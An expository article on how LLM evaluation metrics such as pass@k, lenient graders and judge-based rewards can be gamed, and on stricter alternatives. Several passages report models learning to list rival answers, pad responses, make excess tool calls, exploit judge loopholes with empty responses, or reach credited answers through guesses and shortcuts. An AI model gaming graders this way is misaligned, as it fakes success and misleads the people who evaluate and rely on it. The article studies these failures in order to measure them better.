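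Haas and colleagues don't measure how often models use lists to gain credit. The "Hedged" column in their results table shows the share of questions not attempted, which also includes plain refusals. Other benchmarks have also adapted the SimpleQA grader. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use a version of it in *SEALQA*, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Their version checks whether the main answer is correct and consistent throughout the response. They call this a relaxed protocol, but a response still needs a main answer to pass.

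### What models learn from these rules

A lenient grader has a limited effect on a model that was never trained against it. But if the same grading rule is used as the reward in reinforcement learning, each response that gets credit by listing several answers makes the model more likely to do so again.

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine simulated by another language model. In preliminary experiments, the reward was what the paper calls exact match. The model learned to write very long answers, which raised its chance of including the right one. The researchers replaced the reward with token F1 because it accounts for precision as well as recall.

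The label "exact match" does not seem to fit the behaviour Sun and colleagues describe in their preliminary runs. In their evaluations, an answer must equal one of the reference answers after normalisation to count as an exact match. A long answer that merely includes the right one would score zero, so this rule would not have encouraged the model to write one. Containment does reward such answers, so the preliminary runs probably used it or a similarly loose match. This is an inference from the behaviour, as the account of those runs does not give the formula.

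Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison in *R1-Searcher* that supports that reading. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to search for information, and tried three rewards for the answer. Exact match and containment each gave 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, while the third reward was the token F1 score itself. With containment, the model often wrote long responses with irrelevant information around the correct answer. With exact match, its responses became shorter, which is the opposite of what happened in ZeroSearch.

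Song and colleagues tested each model on three sets of questions that require several facts, and scored its answers by exact match and by containment. The table below shows the averages over the three sets. The last column is the share of responses that contained the reference answer plus something else.

| Reward in training | Exact match score | Containment score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
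| Exact match | 36.3% | 39.7% | 3.4 points |
| Containment | 50.5% | 59.5% | 9.0 points |
| Token F1 | 53.0% | 60.6% | 7.6 points |

Strict exact match removed most of the extra text but produced by far the worst model. Most of its deficit came from two question sets. On one of them it scored 29.0% by exact match, while each of the other models scored more than 50%. Song and colleagues suggest that the rule is too strict for open-ended answers. The model may have done poorly because a correct answer with one extra word received the same −1 as a wrong one, which gave it little to learn from early in training.

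The containment-trained model produced the most extra text, but only slightly more than the model trained on token F1. Extra text can also be harmless, such as a title before a name, and Song and colleagues describe it only as extraneous information. These figures therefore don't show that the model had learned to list rival answers. Training also included a format rule, with a 2-point penalty, that allowed only a short final answer between the answer markers. This limits how much a model can gain from containment. The ZeroSearch observation is more direct evidence of listing as what looks like a deliberate strategy, though it comes from preliminary runs.

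A much larger effect appeared when a reward counted only recall. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same Qwen model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, such as database lookups and molecular-weight calculators. Each question had a reference chain averaging 3.15 calls. One reward was the share of reference calls the model made with the right arguments, with no penalty for additional calls.

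After 100 training steps with this reward, the model made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It made 98.25% of the tool calls it needed, but only 19.70% of its calls were to tools it needed. In 97% of cases it used up its budget and never answered the question. This reward has the same weakness as a coverage metric, because extra calls can raise it but never lower it. It isn't strictly a coverage metric, since a single correct call does not earn full credit.

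When Dariani and colleagues replaced recall with an F1 score over the list of calls, precision rose to 94.33% and recall fell to 89.98%. Repeated calls lowered the score because they made the list longer. The model made almost exactly as many calls as the reference chains, and it always finished with an answer. Two other rewards with a precision term also stopped the excess calls. These runs started without supervised examples of good tool use, so the reward alone shaped the behaviour. A model given such examples might have taken longer to start making excess calls.

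One of those other rewards included a test of whether the final answer contained the reference values verbatim. That reward was the least stable of the three. The model reported 92% of the numerical values to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly. A containment test can thus reject correct answers because of their form, and it does not penalize wrong answers that appear beside correct ones.

### Loopholes in language-model judges

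Judges can also supply the reward in training, and a model may then find responses that fool them. To study this, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of empty response that some judges accept, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:". None of the 14 is a list of candidate answers, so the study does not show whether models learn to exploit judges by hedging.

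Lyu and colleagues' account of how models find loopholes may still apply. They multiplied the rate at which a model already produced each kind of response by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited its judge, it first exploited the loophole with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first loophole in only 6 of the 12.

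Empty responses are naturally very rare. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fell into the 14 groups, and exploitation occurred only after the team planted such responses through fine-tuning. Lists of candidates are probably more common in ordinary output, since the SimpleQA prompts include a rule for them. If so, a judge that accepts lists would be at greater risk than one that accepts a stray bracket, but nobody has measured how often models produce lists that judges accept. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct responses are scarce and each accepted fake has more effect on training. Listing would also help a model most on these problems, because it is usually least sure of the answer there.

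The study has two protections against lists. Each judge saw only the last answer the model had put in a box, the usual notation in mathematics datasets, or the end of the response if there was no box. This makes the model commit to one answer unless it puts several in one box. The prompt for one judge, xVerify, also requires it to compare the final answer with the reference when a response gives several, and to reject the response if the final answer is unclear. No model exploited this judge, but that is weak evidence that the requirement works, because none of the responses xVerify graded in the audit was a list.

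### When a list is the right answer

In medicine, the user often wants a list. A doctor who sees a patient with an unexplained fever writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible causes, and uses it to decide which tests to order. Requiring a single answer would discard useful information. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues therefore used top-10 accuracy in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023). This metric is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first ten entries. On 302 difficult published cases, their model reached 59.1%, compared with 33.6% for doctors without assistance.

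Top-10 accuracy does not penalize wrong answers among the first ten entries and ignores any entries after them. A system that always lists ten diagnoses therefore has an advantage over a doctor who stops at four because the remaining possibilities are remote. Part of any difference between their scores may come from list length alone. Reporting accuracy at one, three, five and ten entries would let readers compare lists of equal length.

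A more direct remedy is to deduct points for each entry. Suppose a list earns 1 point if it contains the correct diagnosis and loses λ points for every entry. An entry is worth including exactly when its probability exceeds λ. With the beliefs of 50%, 30% and 20% from the earlier example, a penalty of 0.1 makes the full list best, 0.25 makes the first two entries best, and 0.4 leaves only the first. Token F1 also penalizes length, but its threshold for adding an entry depends on what is already on the list, which has little to do with the patient's needs.

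The right value of λ depends on what following up an entry involves. λ should be low if the doctor would order a cheap blood test, and much higher if the patient would need surgery to take a tissue sample. The benefit of including the correct diagnosis also varies. A treatable condition that kills within hours may be worth listing at a probability of 2%, while a mild one that clears up without treatment may not be worth listing at 10%. No single penalty for length suits every case, and a benchmark that allows ten entries without penalty has still chosen a penalty of zero for them.

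### Two other failures

Listing several answers is different from guessing when the model should admit that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses this way gives only one answer, so the commit rule does not affect it. In the earlier example, the model's best single answer is right half the time, so guessing earns half a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

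SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but its F-score still encourages guessing. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score if p is greater than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give, crediting Kalai.

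In the results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and got 35.5% of those right. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 34.9 against 28.3. But under a rule that deducted a point for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 would have averaged about 0.03 points per question and GPT-4o about −0.28.

Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −r for a wrong answer. Guessing then improves the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds r/(1 + r), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question, so that the model can abstain when its confidence is lower. Such penalties don't prevent a model from listing several answers. If the judge credits any correct part, a response that lists every candidate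 answer always avoids the penalty. A test therefore needs both a penalty for errors and a rule about which answer counts.

Helff and colleagues (2026) describe models that enumerate cases instead of stating a rule. Asked what distinguishes 3, 6 and 12 from 4, 7 and 10, for example, a model could reply that the first group consists of 3, 6 and 12, without mentioning multiples of three. The whole list is a single answer and every item on it is correct, so the model isn't hedging, and requiring it to commit to one answer wouldn't help. The fault lies in the verifier, which checks the response only against the examples in the question. Testing the response on new numbers would show that it contains no general rule.

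## Lucky guesses and what a large k measures

Even a program that ignores the question can earn a high coverage score if it gets enough attempts. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school contest that researchers often use to test reasoning models, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these numbers at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt. Its pass@k is 1 − 0.999^k, which is 12% for k = 128 and 64% for k = 1,024. With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems, it would guess the correct answer at least once on about 19 of them on average.

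Real models usually do better than guessing uniformly. A model that can't solve a problem may still work out that the answer is even and below 200, which leaves 100 candidates. Random guesses among those would score 72% at k = 128. A high pass@k on AIME therefore doesn't show whether a model solved the problems, narrowed down the answers and guessed, or did some of both.

### A baseline that ignores the question

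In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's coverage could come from guessing. They started from a result in *Large Language Monkeys*, where Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Weak models may have hidden abilities that a good verifier could bring out, or the model may produce so many numbers that one eventually matches the answer key.

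Their baseline counts how often each answer occurs in the MATH training set and gives the k most common ones for every test question. The list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10. Yona and colleagues compared its coverage with that of up to 1,000 samples per model on 128 test problems, and calculated a normalised coverage:

(model's coverage − baseline's coverage) / (1 − baseline's coverage)

A model scores 1 if it solves everything, 0 if it only matches the list, and below 0 if it does worse than the list. All the Pythia models did worse than the list, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters.

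Stronger models beat the list, so the team also tested a mixture, which uses a few model samples and fills the remaining attempts with common answers. These are the results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta, at k = 1,000:

| Source of the 1,000 answers | Coverage | Normalised coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 model samples | 97% | 0.89 |
| 10 model samples and 990 common answers | 91% | 0.67 |
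| 1,000 common answers | 73% | 0 |

Replacing 990 of the samples with fixed guesses lowered coverage by only 6 points, or about eight of the 128 problems. For the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mixture and the model both scored 83% at k = 100, but at k = 1,000 the mixture scored 87% and the model 94%. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The mixture shows that guessing could have produced most of the coverage, though the models may instead have derived answers that were also on the list.

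The written reasoning is more direct evidence. The team read ten correct responses from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model wrote 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and got credit because the answer was 5. The sample is small, but if only half of the model's correct answers had come from bad reasoning, nine or more of the ten would have been bad only about 1% of the time. The result doesn't hold for every model. Brown and colleagues had checked 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier problems, from GSM8K, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%.

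Yona and colleagues repeated the comparison on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions such as which position a given footballer plays. The baseline listed the most common training answers for each type of question. At large k it beat all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the mixture beat both the baseline and the models. For the one model whose results the team broke down by question type, the outcome depended on the number of possible answers. Listing beat sampling for the type with the fewest, which had only 52 different answers in the training set, but sampling won for the types with the most, which had thousands.

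The baseline has two advantages over a model. It uses information about which answers were common in training, although on MATH, listing the positive integers did about as well until k reached roughly 100. It also never repeats an answer, while a model's independent samples often do. A model with some ability on a problem can therefore still fall below the baseline, because most of its samples give the same few answers.

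### Unit tests, proofs and the choice of k

The baseline works only where answers are short and come from a limited set. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to longer or free-form output, but they expect the problem to extend further. For example, someone who doesn't know which land mammal has the longest tail could get credit by listing land mammals until they reached the giraffe.

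The usual reply is that luck matters much less in programming and formal mathematics. There is no short list of common programs or proofs to try, and random text will almost never pass a thorough set of unit tests or a proof checker. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, describes pass@k as a metric for tasks with good verification, such as unit tests, where it shows how often more attempts lead to a solution. A proof is still valid if it takes ten thousand attempts to find, but a lucky guess on AIME is useful only to someone who already has the answer key.

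This reply depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a task asks for a program that answers yes or no, and ten test cases check it. A program that tosses a coin for each case passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, which is about the chance of guessing the answer to an AIME problem. Tests that compare long outputs are far harder to pass by luck.

Researchers also disagree about how large k should be. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) defends large values because reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct line of reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it. If a model never solves a problem in many samples, there is nothing to reward. But Yona and colleagues warn that when the verifier is an answer key, it also rewards bad reasoning that ends in the right number. A high pass@k then shows that the model will receive rewards, but not that they will be for correct reasoning.

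*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead limits k to 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. That limit works well on AIME, where the random guesser scores only 3% at k = 32. On a test with only 30 possible answers, a guesser choosing randomly among them would score 66%. A random guesser reaches 50% when k is about 0.69 times the number of possible answers, so no single limit suits every benchmark.

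### Cover@τ and the weights inside pass@k

Dragoi and colleagues propose setting a minimum success rate instead of limiting k. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems whose success rate is at least τ. It measures how many problems a model can sometimes solve when τ is low, and how many it solves reliably when τ is high. Model A in the first section, which always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, has a Cover@τ of 50% at every threshold above zero. Model B, which solves every problem half the time, has 100% up to τ = 0.5 and 0% above that.

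Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. At any point τ, the slope of the single-problem formula 1 − (1 − τ)^k is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so adding up the slope from 0 to a problem's success rate p gives

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, for τ from 0 to p

The thresholds from 0 to p are exactly those at which this problem counts towards Cover@τ. Averaging over all the problems therefore gives

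pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1 and form a standard probability distribution called Beta(1, k). For k = 1 they are all equal, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. As k grows, the weight moves towards zero:

| k | Average threshold | 99% of the weight lies below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 36.9% |
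| 128 | 0.78% | 3.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.10% | 0.45% |

At k = 1,024, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts almost as much as one it solves every time. The AIME guesser's Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.001 and zero above it. Its pass@1,024 is 64% because 64% of the metric's weight is on values of τ below 0.001.

As the number of samples grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems with a success rate above zero. This limit is not very informative for a language model, because ordinary sampling gives every token some probability. Every answer the model could write therefore has some chance of appearing, and pass@k tends to 100%. The limit can be lower if the sampling settings exclude the least likely tokens. Pass@k is still informative at any finite k, but at large k it mainly separates problems with tiny success rates from those with even smaller ones.

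Dragoi and colleagues found a case close to this limit in OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. Across all the problems in one of its probability tests, the correct answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100%. A random guesser who knew the 30 values would reach 99% with 136 guesses per problem.

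They then compared this model with versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, using a related test that differed from the training problems. The original model had the higher pass@k at large k. It also did well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%. Averaged over five OMEGA tasks, the original model reached a success rate of at least 20% on 14.9% of the problems, and of at least 80% on only 1.1%. A version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reached those success rates on 22.7% and 12.0% of the problems.

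The threshold can also change how the trained models rank. On a set of integration problems, the model trained with GRPO had the best pass@1 (59.7%) and the best Cover@0.2 (66.0%). But its Cover@0.8 was only 48.7%, compared with 56.3% for a model trained with KL-Cov, a method meant to preserve exploration.

Cover@τ measures reliability, which isn't the same as reasoning. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. About 1.2% of its samples will be complete, sound solutions. A threshold of 2.5% would exclude this problem along with the lucky guesses, even though 1.2% is about 12 times the success rate of random guessing on AIME. Dragoi and colleagues criticize pass@k on tasks with a limited set of answers, such as numerical mathematics, where rare successes are most likely to be luck.

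### Metrics that require repeated success

Some tasks need a system that succeeds every time. A customer-service agent that refunds the right order in seven conversations out of ten would cause constant trouble. For such tasks, *τ-bench* introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k independent samples are correct, averaged over problems. If a problem's success rate is p, its pass^k is p^k. At p = 0.7 and k = 8, pass@8 is 99.99% and pass^8 is 5.8%. If c of n samples are correct, the unbiased estimate of a problem's pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k in which every sample is correct.

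Pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ, by the same derivation. The weights are kτ^(k−1), which are largest near τ = 1. For k = 8, the average threshold is 89%, compared with 11% for pass@8.

Pass^k removes the incentive to hedge. If a model assigns probability p_i to answer i being correct and gives that answer with probability q_i, its expected pass^k is Σ p_i q_i^k. This can't exceed Σ p_i q_i, which is at most the largest p_i, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving its most likely answer. In the 60/40 example, always giving the first answer scores 60% on pass^8, while splitting the samples evenly scores 0.4%.

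Requiring repeated success also nearly eliminates credit for random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options has about one chance in ten million of being right ten times in a row. But a model that always chooses the third option will be right every time on about a fifth of the questions. Pass^k gives full credit on those questions, just as pass@1 does.

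Recent agents show large gaps between the two metrics. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% of them every time. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of its attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If its success rate had been 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. It must therefore be almost perfectly reliable on nearly half the tasks and much weaker on the others, which puts it closer to Model A than to Model B.

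*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 160 accounting tasks. Of the nine models tested, Muse Spark 1.1 had the best pass@8, at 21.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best pass^8, at 2.6%. Different models lead on the two metrics, but 2.6% is only about four tasks, so one or two tasks could change the order on pass^8.

G-Pass@k covers the cases between these extremes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, define it as the probability that at least a share τ of k samples is correct. With c correct samples out of n, the estimate for one problem is

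Σ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from τk (rounded up) to k

Each term is the share of groups of k that contain exactly j correct samples. When τ is close to zero, one correct sample is enough and G-Pass@k equals pass@k. When τ is 1, it equals pass^k. For k = 8, three success rates give the following scores:

| Correct samples required | p = 0.1 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
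| At least 1 (pass@8) | 57.0% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| At least 4 | 0.5% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |
| At least 6 | under 0.01% | 55.2% | 99.4% |
| All 8 (pass^8) | under 0.01% | 5.8% | 66.3% |

Pass@8 barely distinguishes a success rate of 0.7 from one of 0.95, while pass^8 separates them widely. Liu and colleagues also define mG-Pass@k, which averages the scores at the stricter half of the thresholds. For k = 16, it averages the scores for requiring at least 9 correct samples, at least 10, and so on up to all 16.

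They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on a new set of competition problems, with 48 samples per problem. DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable, solved 81.1% when it took its most probable token at each step, and 69.5% when 16 samples all had to be correct. GPT-4o solved 44.8% and 22.2%. The stricter rule also reversed some rankings. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct led Mistral Large by 57.6% to 41.6% on single answers, but trailed it by 27.9% to 32.9% under the stricter rule.

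### Unstable rankings and a Bayesian alternative

Pass@k can also be a noisy way to compare models. According to its project page, *Don't Pass@k* ranked 11 reasoning models after 8 trials per question, and the ranking changed after one more trial. It changed again at 16 trials, and the order on AIME 2025 had still not fully settled at 80.

The estimator from the first section helps explain the noise. Suppose a model fails a problem in all 80 samples. If one of those samples had succeeded by luck, the estimated pass@1 for that problem would rise from 0 to 1.25%, but the estimated pass@8 would rise from 0 to 10%. On a 30-question contest, this one sample adds a third of a percentage point to pass@8, eight times what it adds to pass@1. Another success on a problem the model already solves half the time adds almost nothing to pass@8. Pass@8 therefore depends heavily on rare successes, which vary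 most from run to run.

In the paper itself, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian method called Bayes@N. It begins by treating every possible success rate for a question as equally likely, then updates this belief after N trials. If c of the trials are correct, the estimated success rate is

(c + 1) / (N + 2)

A question answered correctly in three of four trials scores 4/6, or 67%, and one answered correctly in none of four scores 1/6. The model's score is the average over all questions, and the same calculation gives its uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring one model better only if the difference in scores is large compared with the uncertainty in both. The method also extends to partial credit.

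Since (c + 1)/(N + 2) rises linearly with c, Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy, which is the usual estimate of pass@1. Bayes@N also provides a measure of uncertainty, which can be large. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per question, Bayes@N ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 trials.

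The team ran the 11 models 80 times on each of four mathematics contests and counted how many trials each metric needed before its ranking matched a reference ranking and kept matching it. On one contest, Bayes@N needed 44.2 trials on average and the best version of pass@k needed 69.5. On another, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, pass@k's ranking often never reached a lasting match with the reference.

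The reference was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials. This favours Bayes@N, which ranks models by average accuracy at every N. A metric that measures something else could be perfectly stable and still disagree with the reference. For example, model A has the higher pass@1 and model C has the higher pass@8, however many samples we draw. In a simulation with artificial models, all the metrics eventually agreed but pass@k took longer, so at least there the difference was noise. There is good evidence that pass@k is an inefficient way to find the model with the best average accuracy, but this doesn't show that it is wrong for measuring coverage.

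### Right answers by guess-and-check

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) point out that none of these alternatives examines the reasoning. They also found that, in a metric that does try to check it, the judges accepted solutions with planted errors almost as often as clean ones. Measuring reliability can't replace such a check, because a model can use the same shortcut every time.

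In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem was meant to test with a search, a guess, or a remembered answer that the model only checked for consistency. In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt from the metal's share of its mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the share matched, but never calculated the shares for the rival compounds.

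Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. They made up 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The share of credited answers reached by a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Shortcuts also seemed more common where candidate answers are easy to check. They made up 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but 16% of solutions on a difficult physics benchmark.

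These rates come from a panel of language models that agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for this reason. However, only one expert labelled each solution, and what counts as a shortcut is sometimes debatable. In another of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root of the product, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the match proves the answer correct. The model avoided the intended number theory, but its solution is good enough for someone who only wants the primes.

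The study examined individual solutions and did not measure pass@k. It shows that even a single sample can contain many attempts, because the model can try candidates in its reasoning and check them against the problem's conditions. Drawing more samples would give each shortcut more chances to succeed, but nobody has measured how much of a large-k score comes from this.

Ren and colleagues also tested instructions that discourage shortcuts and let the model say it cannot solve the problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the accuracy of three models on 1,008 solutions fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and they declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, but the models also no longer solved some problems that they had been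 solving properly.

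## Choosing one answer from many samples

A set of samples that contains the right answer is useful only to someone who can tell which sample is right. The selection gap measures how much accuracy a system loses in choosing one sample. It is pass@k minus the accuracy of the answer the system submits after drawing k samples. If a model's pass@100 is 90% and 60% of its submitted answers are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. On average the gap can't be negative, because a selector can submit only what the model sampled.

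### Four kinds of selector

A majority vote takes the final answer from each sample, groups the equal ones and submits the most common. It needs no second model, but it works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

Best-of-N scores each of the N samples with a reward model, which is trained to predict how good a response is. The system submits the sample with the highest score, even if its answer is rare. A weighted vote combines this method with majority voting by adding up the scores of all the samples that share an answer and submitting the answer with the highest total.

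Two working programs almost never match word for word, so a vote on programs has to compare what they do. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI report, describes how o1-ioi, a model trained for programming contests, did this with tests it wrote itself. The model wrote programs that generate random inputs for a task, and others that check whether an input obeys the task's rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers approved it. It then ran every candidate program on 256 of these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs were identical. The groups show which programs agree, but the system doesn't have the correct outputs, so it still has to guess which group is right. OpenAI's later model o3 learned a partial solution during training. It often wrote a second, simple program that was too slow for the contest, and compared the two programs'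 outputs.

An exact verifier accepts every correct sample and rejects every incorrect one, so a system that submits the first sample to pass has a selection gap of zero. The Lean proof checker comes close to being an exact verifier for formal proofs.

### Five correct samples in a hundred

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem 100 times. It answers 12 in 40 samples, 18 in 25 samples and 15 in 5 samples. The other 30 samples all give different answers. The correct answer is 15, so the problem counts as solved for pass@100, but a majority vote submits 12. Drawing more samples would make the vote more likely to fail, because 12 is the model's most common answer.

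Voting fails when many samples make the same mistake, but it can still pick the correct answer when correct samples are rare if the errors are scattered. If the 95 wrong samples had given 95 different answers, the correct answer, 15, would have won with the same five votes.

A reward model could still pick one of the five correct samples, but it has to score that sample above all 95 wrong ones. If each wrong sample independently has a 2% chance of outscoring the best correct one, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^95, or about 85%. An exact verifier that checked the samples in random order would find a correct one after about 17 checks on average.

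Hedging makes voting less accurate. In the earlier 60/40 example, the best policy for pass@8 gives the more likely answer 51.4% of the time. A vote over 101 such samples would choose that answer only about 61% of the time and would be right in about 52% of cases. A model that always gave the more likely answer would be right in 60% of cases without voting.

### Coverage rises while selection stalls

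In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured the gap between coverage and selection accuracy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. They selected answers by majority vote, best-of-N and weighted vote. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap therefore grew from about 42 percentage points to 57.

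Voting levels off because the most common answer is usually clear after 100 samples, and a correct answer that turns up once in the next thousand doesn't change it. The reward model could in principle have selected such an answer, but it didn't. Part of the gap between coverage and selection accuracy may not be worth closing, because some of the coverage on MATH comes from lucky guesses, and a selector arguably should reject a correct number reached through nonsensical reasoning.

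Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that drawing more samples does not reliably fix either method. They study a system that draws N samples and may submit k different answers. For voting, they construct problems on which several wrong answers are each more likely than the correct one, so the vote keeps failing no matter how large N is. Even a weighted vote with a perfectly accurate reward model fails if the correct answer is rare enough.

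Best-of-N fails differently. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error is ε², averaged over the responses the model tends to write. In the worst case, the loss compared with a perfect answer is at least proportional to

√(N ε² / k)

until it reaches a constant, so it grows with the number of samples. A small average error can hide a few rare responses with greatly inflated scores. The more samples the system draws, the more likely it is to draw one of these, and best-of-N then submits it.

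Their own method, Best-of-Majority, uses the vote as a filter and the reward model as the judge:

1. Draw N samples and count how often each answer occurs.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α.
3. Score the remaining answers with the reward model.
4. Submit the k answers with the highest scores.

In the example with 100 samples, a threshold of 3.75% leaves only the answers 12, 18 and 15. The reward model then chooses among three answers instead of 33, and none of the 30 one-off answers can win through an inflated score. Di and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the worst-case loss is roughly proportional to √(ε² / (p k)), plus the reward model's error on the correct answer. Here p is the probability that one sample is correct. N doesn't appear in this bound, so drawing more samples no longer does harm. They also prove that no other method can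 have a substantially better worst case.

The practical gains are smaller. With 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was as follows.

| Method | 1 answer submitted | 2 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.5% | 86.8% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 1.5% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 89.8% |

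When only one answer is submitted, the better threshold beats the vote by five problems out of 500, but the team compared the thresholds on these same problems. On the 2024 AIME contest, best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, as the theory predicts, while Best-of-Majority held steady.

The filter discards any correct answer that occurs less often than the threshold, and the threshold in the proof depends on p, which is unknown for a new problem. At α = 1.5%, an answer that appears in 5 of 500 samples never reaches the reward model. Best-of-Majority therefore can't recover the rare successes that account for most of the growth in coverage at large k.

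A model can also check its own candidates. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), Li, Shan and colleagues found that the gain over a majority vote reached more than 5 points when the votes were widely split, but was almost zero when most samples agreed.

### Contests with a submission limit

Programming contests limit or penalise wrong submissions, so a system that enters one does worse if it selects poorly among its samples. DeepMind's AlphaCode was an early example of such a system. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the metric n@k, the share of problems solved when a system draws k samples and may submit n of them to the hidden tests. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every sample. The paper mostly reported 10@k, partly to stop systems from exploiting the metric by running the hidden tests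 an unreasonable number of times.

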